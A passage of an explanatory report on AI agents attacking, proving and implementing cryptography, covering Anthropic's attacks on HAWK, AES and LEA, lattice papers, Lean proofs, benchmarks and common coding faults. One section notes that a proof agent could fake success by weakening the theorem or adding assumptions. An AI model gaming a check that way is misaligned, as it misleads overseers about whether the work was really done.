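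Anthropic posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list on 28 July 2026. The HAWK team withdrew its scheme on 29 July, and NIST now marks it as withdrawn by its submitters. The Hacker News reports that the team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the problem an attacker must solve. The obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would have made HAWK too large to compete. Some early reports still describe HAWK as a candidate because they appeared before the withdrawal. The Hacker News also did so on 29 July, but added the withdrawal later that day.

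Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor that summarised the mailing-list discussion, says that a cryptographer outside the team independently confirmed the result within about five hours. The Hacker News had found no replies and no independent reproduction when it checked, so the five-hour confirmation rests on the vendor's account. The designers' own confirmation is stronger evidence because it went against their interests. Qtonic Quantum also says that the withdrawal came about 17 hours after the post, but the designers had had the attack since June, so this is not how long the check took.

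None of this confirms Anthropic's account of how the attack was found, because a working attack shows that the mathematics is sound regardless of who did it. The company says the agents worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, under a researcher who was not a lattice specialist and gave mostly organisational advice. Qtonic Quantum mentions a separate, weaker attack on HAWK that a researcher produced with GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July. If that is accurate, Anthropic's model was not the only one capable of useful work on the scheme.

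### A human attack that failed the same test

A month earlier, a human team had published a more ambitious attack on HAWK. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an algorithm that would recover the secret key in polynomial time, which would have made even the largest version breakable in principle. The argument relied on four unproven assumptions about numbers. The team said they had not tested these assumptions in experiments and did not claim to have broken HAWK.

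Saarinen tried to program the attack over 48 hours with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as assistants, giving them perhaps a few hundred instructions. The algorithm makes random attempts until one succeeds, so it is fast only if enough attempts succeed. Seventeen of 2,467 attempts succeeded for a toy version with *n* = 8, and none of 51 did for *n* = 16.

Fifty-one attempts are too few to be conclusive, so Saarinen also examined the class number, a quantity from number theory that he linked to how rarely an attempt succeeds. Its average rose from 242 to 87,330 when *n* doubled. If it keeps growing at a similar rate, the number of attempts needed will grow faster than any polynomial. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption.

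Saarinen's estimate of the growth is itself a heuristic, but Cong Ling, one of the attack's designers, accepted the conclusion. Ling wrote on NIST's forum on 30 July that colleagues using AI had soon found that one of the assumptions was invalid. Here the models instead helped to refute a human claim, by turning it into a program. Nelson and colleagues' paper had looked plausible enough to need a serious answer, and Saarinen published one ten days after the paper appeared.

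### Seven-round AES: an attack too large to run

On the same day as the HAWK attack, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker computes part of the cipher from one end and stores the results in an enormous table. The attacker then guesses part of the key, works from the other end, and looks for a match in the table.

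In the best earlier version of the attack, one stage had to look up each of 256 possible values. Mythos Preview designed a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup replaces 256. Anthropic says the model named it the Möbius Bridge.

A simpler case shows how a fingerprint can make a guess unnecessary. Suppose the table contains the list 10, 14, 25, and the attacker sees the same list with an unknown number added to every entry. He could try every possible number, or he could compare the differences between neighbours, 4 and 11, which stay the same whatever the number is. The transformation in AES is more complicated than addition, so finding something it leaves unchanged is much harder.

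The new fingerprint takes longer to compute than the old one, which offsets part of the gain. The model also found other savings, and Anthropic puts the overall improvement at 200 to 800 times, or roughly eight to ten bits, depending on how one measures running time.

Nobody can run either version of the attack. Both require the attacker to obtain encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice under one key, which would take about 1.3 quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. A faster lookup does not reduce the number of messages needed. Full AES also has three more rounds than the version attacked.

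Anthropic's code tests the attack in pieces. According to The Hacker News, it recovers a complete key from a smaller AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For real seven-round AES, it measures how much computation individual table entries and guesses take, and Anthropic projects the total from these measurements. Separate programs in C, Python and Rust test the claims about the components.

These tests would expose many mistakes. For example, a short program would show if the fingerprint changed when the guessed value changed. But the claimed speed-up also depends on how many times each step runs and on whether the steps work together at full size. Every component test could pass and the total could still be wrong because of a miscount. The 24-bit cipher gives some protection, since all the steps have to work together on it, but computation that is negligible in a small cipher may matter in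 a large one.

People had to check the rest by reading the argument. The model developed the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and the company says that learning the subject, checking the attack and preparing the paper took several hundred hours. Neither researcher was a cryptographer, so they could not rely on their own sense of what looked wrong and had to learn the field before they could judge the result. A specialist might have been much quicker, but the month shows how slow checking can be when an agent works beyond the knowledge of the people responsible for it. Anthropic says it also consulted academics, but does not say who checked which part.

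The cryptographer Matthew Green also writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that anyone can test July's HAWK attack by running the code, but that a subtle speed-up like the one found for AES the same month is hard to validate. He adds that models are better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones, so an expert may spend weeks on an argument that turns out to be worthless. Qtonic Quantum reports that participants on NIST's mailing list had similar worries and asked for AI-assisted claims to come with machine-checkable proofs or working attacks on reduced versions of a scheme. One participant warned that claims would otherwise arrive faster than people could agree on them.

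### Thirteen-round LEA: quick to check, not yet fully understood

Anthropic's attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, can be checked by running it, unlike the AES attack. It works on a version with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds. The best published attack on that version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, too many to run in practice. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages, or about a billion. They take up about 17 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

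The researchers could choose a random key, hide it from the program and see whether the attack found it. Anthropic says in one place that this takes under an hour on a desktop computer and in another that it takes a few hours. Because the attack runs from beginning to end, the company is much more confident about it.

Anthropic's researchers understood the LEA attack less well than the AES attack when they announced it. They did not yet know exactly how many messages it needs, why some keys are harder to recover than others, or how far it extends to 14 rounds. Testers don't need these answers to see whether the program finds keys. But because some keys are harder to recover, a few successes would not show how often the attack works, so a careful tester would try many random keys and report the failures too. As of July, Anthropic had not published the full attack, so outsiders could not yet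 repeat the test.

### The lattice papers: what they claim

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, based on work by an internal research version of Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on the kind of problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are NIST's main standards for key exchange and signatures that withstand quantum computers.

These standards rely on a problem called learning with errors. The attacker receives many linear equations in secret unknowns, each with a small random error added to its result. A computer could quickly solve exact equations by elimination, but here elimination magnifies the errors until the answer can't be recovered. The best known methods instead search for short vectors in a lattice.

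An unstructured version of the problem uses random coefficients throughout, which makes the keys large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by building the coefficients from blocks with a repeating algebraic pattern, where *n* is the size of a block and *k* is the number of blocks. The new attack exploits this pattern, so it does not apply to unstructured lattices.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a new panel of cryptographers, some of whom received the results on 16 November. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as quasi-polynomial if *k* stays fixed, meaning that it grows like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. If the multiple is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the running time is 2⁸¹ for *n* = 512 and 2¹⁰⁰ for *n* = 1024. In an exponential attack, doubling *n* would double the exponent.

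The same formula would give an alarmingly low 2⁶⁴ for *n* = 256, the block size in both standards, only if the multiple were 1. The true multiple is much larger and grows with *k*. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Trying every possible 256-bit key takes 2²⁵⁶, so the attack is vastly slower than the methods cryptographers already knew, which are themselves impractical.

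The result also has limited relevance to the standards because the new attack gains its advantage as the block size, *n*, grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. The result is important because cryptographers had expected the repeating pattern to weaken security much less than this. One reviewer told NPR that the attack came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter".

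NPR compares 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with the number of atoms in the universe because it reads the figure as a number of quantum bits, but CIRG gives it as a number of operations. A quantum computer can carry out many operations on the same bits, so CIRG's figure does not show how large the machine would have to be. The attack is infeasible on either reading.

The other three papers support the security of lattice systems. Anthropic reported finding no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence when the searcher tried harder, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they put into each.

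### The rumours and the review group's advice

For two weeks before publication, outsiders knew that something had been found but not what it was. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that people on social media falsely claimed AI had broken RSA, the older public-key system still in wide use. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA. The papers had no bearing on RSA because it doesn't use lattices.

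Secrecy before publication gives the people affected time to prepare, and in HAWK's case it let the designers check the attack privately. In November, it also meant the public could not test a rumour. Anyone can test a claim to have broken RSA by asking for the factors of a large published number, but only if the claim is public and specific.

CIRG recommends that organisations continue to adopt the new standards. Waiting would prolong their reliance on older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. It also advises them to choose the highest security level each application can support. This fits the attack's formula, in which a larger *k* means a larger exponent. The panel recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, and it asks NIST to standardise a wider range of designs.

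The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever make the real standards easier to break. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was more worried. He told NPR that the findings may point to a weakness that later technology could exploit, given how fast AI is advancing in mathematics. The current estimate of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is very far from practical, but nobody can use it to predict how much a new idea would lower it.

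CIRG's estimate is also partly the work of AI, as the panel says it used models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need. This matters little for the present conclusion, because even an error of several hundred bits would not make the attack practical. It would matter more if a future estimate came close to the security level that the standards claim.

### What the Lean proofs leave unchecked

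Anthropic published Lean versions of its proofs. As with any proof assistant, checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether its formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

A seven-line formal theorem from OpenAI, which Saarinen prints as an example, shows the difficulty. It concerns the hardness of a lattice problem. A reader can see that a number *c* must lie between 0 and 1/2, but the conclusion is a single expression containing the name "NPHardPromise", whose meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the code. If one of those definitions were too weak, the theorem would be easier to prove than the title suggests, and Lean would still accept it.

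A formal statement can differ from the paper's claim in ways that go unnoticed. It might include an extra condition that the paper leaves out, or a condition that no lattice satisfies, in which case the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. For a claim about speed, the statement also has to define what counts as one step. If the definition allowed unlimited work in a single step, a slow algorithm could count as fast. Nobody has reported such a fault in Anthropic's proofs.

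Martin reported on 1 December that no human mathematicians had independently checked the proofs, and that by Anthropic's own account only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. A model can be useful for this comparison and can check far more definitions than a tired person. But if it misread a definition in the same way as the model that wrote it, the comparison would miss the error. A mathematician who read only the definitions and final statements, and let Lean check the steps in between, could provide most of the missing assurance with much less work than checking the proofs in full.

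Human reviewers saw the results before publication. Three of them spoke to NPR, and CIRG examined the findings for two weeks. They judged what the attack would mean and what resources it would take, which they could do without checking every step. CIRG calls its statement an initial assessment.

Two human-devised quantum attacks on lattices show how quickly experts can find an error when a claim is important enough. In 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for lattice problems and withdrew the claim within days, after others found a mistake. In early August 2026, Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to lattices. Saarinen used AI to help examine it and found that at least two of its lemmas looked wrong. That left open whether someone could repair the proof. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum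 Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved by 15 August that the algorithm itself can't work, because it discards information it needs later.

Anthropic's papers have some protection against the type of error that Saarinen suspected in Simon's proof, because an attempt to formalise that proof in Lean would have failed at a false lemma. The two weeks of private review are also mildly reassuring, since Chen's and Simon's claims failed within about two weeks. But hundreds of specialists could read those two papers at once, while only a small group saw Anthropic's before 30 November.

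## Can an agent show that a cryptographic design is secure?

One working attack proves that a scheme is broken, but no number of failed attacks proves that it is secure, because the next attacker may try something new, as the two models that broke SpoC did. When an agent fails to break a full-strength scheme in Fluri and colleagues' benchmark, nobody can tell whether it missed an attack or there was none to find.

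To show that a design is secure, an agent therefore has to write a proof, and somebody has to be able to check it. Cryptographers had trouble checking proofs long before language models existed. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of agents that writes cryptographic proofs, cites Shai Halevi's 2005 complaint that the field produces more proofs than it carefully verifies.

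### How a security reduction works

In a security reduction, one assumes that some adversary can win the security game and builds a program that uses this adversary to solve a problem believed to be hard. If the problem really is hard, no such adversary exists.

Many of these proofs use game hopping. The person writing the proof starts from the real game and changes it a little at a time until the adversary clearly cannot win. They also work out how much each change could affect the adversary's chances. In HOPSCOTCH, a tool described in *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026), the user justifies each change either by showing that the games before and after it look the same to the adversary or by a reduction to an assumption, and Lean checks the result.

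The security proof for one textbook encryption scheme needs two hops. Two parties share a key *k*, and a function F maps *k* and a 128-bit input to a 128-bit output. To encrypt a 128-bit message M, the sender picks a random 128-bit number *r* and sends *r* together with F(*k*, *r*) ⊕ M, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. We assume that no efficient program can distinguish F with a secret key from a truly random function with an advantage above some tiny ε. The game is the chosen-plaintext game without the public key, and the adversary asks for *q* encryptions.

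1. Game 0 is the real game.
2. In Game 1, the challenger replaces F with a truly random function. If the adversary's guesses changed noticeably, anyone could use the adversary to tell F from a random function: run it, encrypt its messages with the unknown function, and watch what it guesses. So the probability of any given guess changes by at most ε.
3. In Game 2, the challenger picks a fresh random mask for every message, even if *r* repeats. The adversary sees no difference from Game 1 unless *r* does repeat. There are fewer than *q*²/2 pairs of messages, and each pair shares an *r* with probability 1/2¹²⁸, so this hop changes the probability by at most *q*²/2¹²⁹.
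4. In Game 2 every ciphertext is a random string whatever the message was. It carries no information about the hidden bit, and the advantage is exactly 0.

The advantage is the difference between two probabilities, one for each value of the hidden bit. Each probability changes by at most ε + *q*²/2¹²⁹, so the adversary's advantage in the real game is at most 2ε + *q*²/2¹²⁸.

The formula is more useful than just saying that the scheme is secure. After 2⁴⁰ messages the second term is 2⁻⁴⁸, which is negligible for most purposes. After 2⁶⁴ messages it reaches 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. This reflects an actual weakness in the scheme, because by then *r* has repeated with a probability of about 39%, and two ciphertexts with the same *r* reveal how their messages differ.

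### A true theorem with a weak guarantee

Some reductions lose far more. In a common type of proof for signatures, the program built from the adversary must guess in advance which of the adversary's *q* hash computations the forged signature will use. Its guess has a 1 in *q* chance of being right, so the theorem only bounds the chance of a forgery at *q* times the chance of solving the hard problem.

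Suppose attackers with a given amount of computing power can solve the problem with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, and the adversary makes 2⁴⁰ hash queries. The proof then limits the probability of forgery to at most 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸. It therefore supports only 88 of the 128 bits of security the designer claimed. A trillion processors that would need eleven billion years for 2¹²⁸ operations would finish 2⁸⁸ in less than four days.

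The scheme may well have its full 128 bits of security, but because the bound is loose, the proof doesn't rule out an attack that takes 2⁸⁸ operations. To guarantee 128 bits, the designer would have to start from a problem with 168 bits of hardness, which usually means larger keys and slower signing. If an agent reports that "security reduces to problem X" but leaves out the factor *q*, the statement is true but can mislead anyone choosing parameters.

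### Where else a proof can fail

A loose bound leaves the theorem true. Other faults leave it false or irrelevant:

- The game may be the wrong one. A proof in the chosen-plaintext game gives no protection to the company whose crashing software acted as a decryption oracle.
- The scheme may not satisfy an assumption in the argument. The designers of the encryption scheme DAGS relied on three independent random functions, but their specification used one hash function for all three without saying how to keep them apart. Fluri and colleagues found that a program could follow it faithfully and leak exactly what the design was supposed to hide.
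- A lemma may be false, as in KINDI.

KINDI lets a sender use a public key to produce a ciphertext that the receiver decrypts to a fresh shared key. An adversary may submit any ciphertext to the decryption oracle except the one it is attacking. As with LIMA, if it can alter that ciphertext without changing the key inside, it can submit the altered version and learn the key. The standard defence is the Fujisaki–Okamoto transformation, in which the receiver encrypts the decrypted message again and rejects the ciphertext unless the result matches it.

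Encrypting again takes time, and KINDI's designers deliberately left it out. They justified this with a false lemma, which states that only one ciphertext can decrypt to a given key. If that were true, the comparison would be unnecessary. In attacks like the one Mythos 5 used to recover the secret key, the attacker sends many altered ciphertexts and notes which ones the receiver still decrypts to the same key. How much a ciphertext can be altered before this fails depends on the secret key, so each result reveals a little of it.

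The error was easy to confirm once somebody had found it. A single counterexample is enough to disprove an "only one" lemma, and the attack script could be rerun against fresh keys. Most mistakes in proofs cannot be confirmed so easily.

### A gap that a language model found in a published proof

Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev's paper *SNARGs for NP from LWE* claimed a result that cryptographers had wanted for decades. A SNARG is a very short proof that a computation was done correctly, and anyone can check it much faster than they could repeat the computation. Earlier constructions relied on idealised hash functions, unusual assumptions or extremely inefficient machinery. Guan and Yogev claimed to need only learning with errors, the problem that also underlies ML-KEM.

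An internal Google model found that the proof did not hold. Guan, Yogev and David Woodruff describe this in a section of *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026). Their prompt told the model to write a review, criticise its own findings, revise the review, criticise it again and then produce a final version, marking every gap and every unproven assumption. They used this process because simply asking the model to check a proof tends to produce superficial reviews or invented errors.

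The final review found that the construction didn't meet the definition it was meant to satisfy. The scheme compresses a long proof into a short digest called a shadow. The definition required two proofs that agree in a certain place to have identical shadows for every choice of random numbers, but the construction achieved this only with high probability. The security proof assumed that no random numbers would break this property, but a cheating prover doesn't have to choose them honestly and could search for the rare ones that do.

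Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, reviewed the paper and the model's criticism and agreed that the gap was fatal. Guan and Yogev accepted this and added a note to their paper. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, by zkSecurity, a security firm that works on such proofs, reports that Guan and Yogev announced the bug a few days after the paper was released and celebrated. They later removed the main claim but saved other parts, according to the same report.

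This is good evidence that a model can find a deep error, since the people with the most to lose confirmed it. But one case does not show how often the method works. Jain and Jin said the model also raised less relevant issues. zkSecurity notes that the account gives no false-positive rate and that neither the model nor its full instructions are public. If a model produced ten plausible objections for each real one, specialists would still have to check all eleven. The finding also invalidates the proof without providing an attack that anyone can run, so confirming it took expert judgement.

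### What the formal tools guarantee

Several programs can take over part of this judgement. They fall into two families that describe an attacker differently.

Symbolic tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin check protocols against the Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the network completely and can intercept, replay, forge and block messages, but cannot break the cryptography. These tools treat a ciphertext as a symbol that can be opened only by a rule such as "decrypting with the right key returns the message". Computational tools such as CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt work with probabilities and games like the ones above.

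| Tool | What a positive result establishes | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| ProVerif | No attack exists within the symbolic description, for any number of sessions | The protocol, the rules for its primitives and the properties to check |
| Tamarin | The same, including for protocols that keep a changing internal state | The same, and sometimes help in finding the proof |
| CryptoVerif | A bound on the adversary's advantage, built from a fixed set of game changes | The scheme, assumptions and goal, and extensive guidance where the fixed set is not enough |
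| EasyCrypt | Every step of the reduction follows, including the bound | The scheme, game, assumptions, theorem and every proof step |

*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), which applies machine learning to Tamarin, explains that the tool sets no limit on the number of sessions, messages or participants. This is a strong guarantee, because many attacks on protocols mix messages from several sessions. But as Ma and colleagues note, symbolic tools treat primitives as perfect and can't express how likely an attack is to succeed. These tools would not reveal a loose bound. They would also miss KINDI's flaw unless the user added a rule for altered ciphertexts, because a perfect ciphertext can't be altered harmlessly.

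KINDI's designers could not have proved the false lemma in EasyCrypt, though they could have entered it as an assumption. EasyCrypt would accept a loose bound, because a loose bound is still a true theorem, so the reader would have to notice the factor of 2⁴⁰.

The user also has to trust the tool. *VCVio* (Tuma, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off. Some frameworks pass every step to the small core of a general proof assistant, which people can audit, but they have struggled to express some modern arguments. ProofFrog, a tool for introductory game-hopping proofs, is easier to use. The user supplies the reductions, and the program rewrites neighbouring games to check whether they become the same. *ProofFrog EasyCrypt* (Stebila, 2026) says that ProofFrog's users have to trust its entire code base, including 82 rewriting rules.

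### How well language models wrote proofs in 2025

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 capture-the-flag challenges, and 30 proofs from university coursework that had never been online. In the capture-the-flag challenges, the solver recovers a hidden text from badly encrypted data. The models came out between late 2024 and mid-2025, so the scores don't measure current agents.

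| Task | Best language model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 97.8% (o3) | 94.1% (best expert) |
| Capture the flag | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.2% (average, on 100 of the challenges) |
| Proofs | 85.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.0% (average) |

Nine of the 17 models scored below 60% on the proofs. One problem is to prove that no single yes-or-no fact about an input stays hidden under every one-way function (a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse). For any given fact, the solution is to take any one-way function and append the fact to its output. The marking scheme gives two points for this construction, two for proving by a reduction that the new function is still hard to reverse, and one for pointing out that the fact is now visible.

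Two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked every answer three times each, using a marking scheme and a reference solution, and the researchers averaged the six marks. On 306 answers that experts had also marked, these averages had a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' marks. That supports the ranking of the tested models, but the markers could still have missed errors in individual proofs, because good and bad answers mostly differ in obvious ways. Each score is also the best of three runs, and someone who needs one proof has no marking scheme for choosing among three.

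Wang and colleagues' experts found that some proofs looked correct at first but had critical flaws, which they say are hard for human graders to detect. Other proofs copied the style of cryptographic arguments without using terms such as "pseudorandom" in their precise sense. In the challenges, the models tended to apply familiar attacks mechanically. Some failures were arithmetic errors, as when GPT-4.1 gave the remainder of 44² divided by 187 as 65 instead of 66, and then concluded that none of the offered answers was right. A code interpreter would have prevented that mistake but not the flawed proofs.

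### How well they wrote input for the formal tools

*CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write the files that formal tools read. Even a simple step is written differently for each tool. "The client sends a hash of n to the server" becomes `send_1(C, S, h(n))` in the symbolic tool Scyther and `out(c, hash(n))` in ProVerif.

The benchmark has 700 files for seven tools, both symbolic and computational, and covers 677 schemes and 160 security properties. It tests whether a model can explain a file, write one from a description, fill gaps, translate between tools and correct faults. The nine models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2025 or earlier, although the paper appeared in July 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 48.7 out of 100.

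| Task for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Files the tool could analyse | Right verdict among those |
|---|---|---|
| Explain (add comments to a file) | 78% | 99% |
| Correct faults | 67% | 75% |
| Fill gaps | 62% | 93% |
| Write from a description | 15% | 62% |
| Translate between tools | 14% | 7% |

Most of the files it wrote from scratch did not run. These failures are harmless because the user sees an error message. Files written by people often fail too. About half of the 3,590 distinct files that Li and colleagues collected from public sources produced an error or timed out.

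The files that run and give the wrong verdict are more dangerous. Li and colleagues counted a verdict of safe or unsafe as right if it matched the literature. Of the 700 reference files, 415 are labelled safe, so a model whose files always produced a verdict of safe would be right 59% of the time. Claude's 62% is hardly better. A file can also produce the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example if it omits the protocol's weak step but the scheme is safe anyway. Li and colleagues report that models often lost details such as which party a message belongs to or whether a value has to be fresh. If a model leaves out a security claim, the tool can't check that claim and may report the scheme as safe.

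Two later systems address this in different ways. *MASTA* (November 2026) divides the writing of a Tamarin file among several agents. A separate Arbiter reads Tamarin's result after each step and sends faults back to the agent responsible, so no agent checks its own work. This should help with files that don't run. But Tamarin checks only the file, so a file that describes a slightly different protocol could still pass. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) lets a person check for such differences. The language model writes a structured draft of what the protocol does, which the person can audit before the system generates the formal version.

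### Agents that write machine-checked proofs

The clearest evidence of what agents can now do comes from ShannonProver, which Ma and colleagues published in July 2026 and tested with newer models than those in either benchmark. They divide a formal proof into three jobs. A human expert specifies the scheme, the security game, the assumptions and the main theorem. One agent, the decomposer, breaks the theorem into intermediate games and lemmas. Other agents prove the lemmas in EasyCrypt, one command at a time, and report back when a lemma looks impossible to prove so the decomposer can change the plan.

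The agents may not alter the theorem or the definitions they receive, and EasyCrypt must accept the finished file with every step proved. Without these rules, an agent could succeed by weakening the theorem or adding a convenient assumption.

Given only the specification and the theorem, ShannonProver completed the proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305, an authenticated-encryption scheme that protects many web connections, in about five hours for about $420. Experts are estimated to have spent several person-months on theirs. The proof for MEE-CBC, an older construction, took two hours, compared with a few person-weeks for experts. Much of the improvement comes from the underlying model. Without ShannonProver, Claude Opus 5 still finished the ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof in eight hours, but Opus 4.8 failed.

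The most instructive mistakes were steps that EasyCrypt accepted. One command replaces a call to a procedure with the procedure's full code. This always changes the goal, which an agent can mistake for progress. But lemmas about the call no longer apply, so the agent may have to prove everything again. ShannonProver reduces the damage by listing the lemmas that fit at each point. Agents made about as many wrong moves with this list as without it, but spent much less of their budget recovering from them. When an agent gets stuck, ShannonProver also starts a fresh one on another route. This raised the success rate from 67% to 90% on the two harder kinds of lemma in a sample of 40.

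EasyCrypt's examples include formal proofs of both schemes, so the models may have seen them in training. This doesn't affect whether the new proofs are valid, but it makes the times a poor guide to how long an agent would need for a scheme nobody has proved secure before. Both schemes are also small by current standards. Ma and colleagues estimate that the formal proof of ML-KEM took more than ten experts one or two years.

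### The statement still needs a reader

With proofs this easy to produce, most of the remaining work is in the specification. Succinct, a company that builds proof systems, had Claude formalise a protocol in Lean and found that people spent most of their time on the definitions and theorem statements, over dozens of rounds of review. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a full protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. Claude also sped up the review by preparing a document that set the Lean code beside English versions of the theorems, but a reader who relies on the English has to check that it matches the code.

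Shared libraries can reduce this work, because many people can check a definition once and then reuse it. *CatCrypt* (Spitters, 2026) describes a Lean library with machine-checked security theorems for 172 protocols and constructions. Spitters reports systematically comparing every bound with its published source, which catches theorems that are weaker than those in the literature. But if a published bound is itself loose, the formal one will be too.

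### Designs by agents

The systems above all start from schemes that people designed, so they give only indirect evidence about whether an agent could propose a good new one. The nearest case is *Ax-Prover* (2025), in which a cryptographer and a proof-writing agent verified the central claim of a paper on branch numbers. A branch number measures how well the mixing step of a cipher spreads a small change. The paper they checked offers a faster way to compute it, so that designers can screen many candidates. They wrote about 2,000 lines of Lean in two working days on a laptop. The agent helped check a design tool, and the cryptographer supplied the knowledge of the field.

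For ChaCha20-Poly1305, ShannonProver relied on a specification and a theorem from experts, which anyone could compare with a public standard. That safeguard is missing when an agent invents the scheme. If one agent writes the scheme, the security game and the theorem, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three, and EasyCrypt will accept a valid proof of the wrong property. A cryptographer should therefore set the game and the required bound before the agent starts the proof. Other agents can then attack the scheme, a use that Fluri and colleagues propose for their benchmark.

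## Can an agent write and review cryptographic code?

A proof that ChaCha20-Poly1305 is secure applies to the scheme on paper, so an agent can still make mistakes when programming it. The worst mistakes often don't show when the program runs, because it still decrypts every message correctly.

### Two messages under one nonce

AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, two widely used authenticated-encryption schemes, encrypt like stream ciphers. They compute a keystream of random-looking bytes from the key and a nonce, then XOR it with the message. A program must never use a nonce twice with the same key, because that produces the same keystream again.

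Suppose a program encrypts "SEND" and then "HOLD" under one key and one nonce. These are the bytes in hexadecimal:

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SEND" | 53 | 45 | 4E | 44 |
| "HOLD" | 48 | 4F | 4C | 44 |
| Keystream | 9A | 3C | E1 | 57 |
| Ciphertext of "SEND" | C9 | 79 | AF | 13 |
| Ciphertext of "HOLD" | D2 | 73 | AD | 13 |
| XOR of the two ciphertexts | 1B | 0A | 02 | 00 |
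| XOR of the two messages | 1B | 0A | 02 | 00 |

The last two rows match because the keystream cancels out. An attacker who sees only the ciphertexts can tell from the final 00 that both messages end in the same letter. If he guesses that the first message was "SEND", he can XOR its bytes with 1B 0A 02 00 and read "HOLD" without learning the key. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) notes that a repeated nonce in GCM also lets an attacker recover the authentication key and forge ciphertexts.

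Choosing each nonce at random normally prevents this. Both schemes usually take 96-bit nonces, so after 2³² messages (about 2⁶³ pairs), the chance of any repeat is about 2⁻³³, or one in 8.6 billion. After 2⁴⁰ messages, about a trillion, it is 2⁻¹⁷, or one in 131,000. But a program that picks one random nonce at the start and keeps using it repeats it on the second message, and a test that encrypts and decrypts passes in both cases.

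### Other faults that leave the output correct

Code can leak a secret through how long it runs. *DALC-CT* (2026), which presents a method for detecting such leaks, traces the attack to Paul Kocher, who showed in 1996 that careful timing could reveal RSA keys. The defence is constant-time code, which avoids branches, memory accesses and arithmetic whose duration depends on secret data. Such code is hard to write, and a compiler can reintroduce timing differences when it optimises the program.

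*How we avoided side-channels in our new post-quantum Go cryptography libraries* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents two Claude-generated functions as warnings. Both are meant to perform a step of ML-DSA that divides a number by a fixed divisor and keeps the quotient and remainder. The first function branches on the number and uses ordinary division, which can take a processor longer for some numbers than for others. This kind of division enabled the KyberSlash attack on early versions of what became ML-KEM.

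The second function replaces the branches with bit masks but still divides. It also has a sign error that the post doesn't mention. For an input of 0, it returns a quotient of 0 and a remainder of −1. Any ordinary test would catch the wrong remainder, but not the division. Trail of Bits multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal and then runs two correction steps, whether or not the result needs them.

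**Skipped validation.** The program accepts something it should reject, such as a forged signature or another website's certificate. Tests with honest inputs all pass.

**Weak randomness.** A 256-bit key is only as unpredictable as the seed it comes from. If the seed has 32 bits, there are only about 4.3 billion possible keys. Each one still looks random, but a processor that tries a billion a second can try them all in about four seconds.

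Suppose a shop's server uses one key to authenticate both customer numbers and prices, without **domain separation**. The tag it issued for customer number 10 is then also valid for a price of 10. Putting a label such as "price:" in front of the data before computing the tag prevents this. The DAGS specification also lacked domain separation, since it used one hash function in three roles.

### How often do models write such faults?

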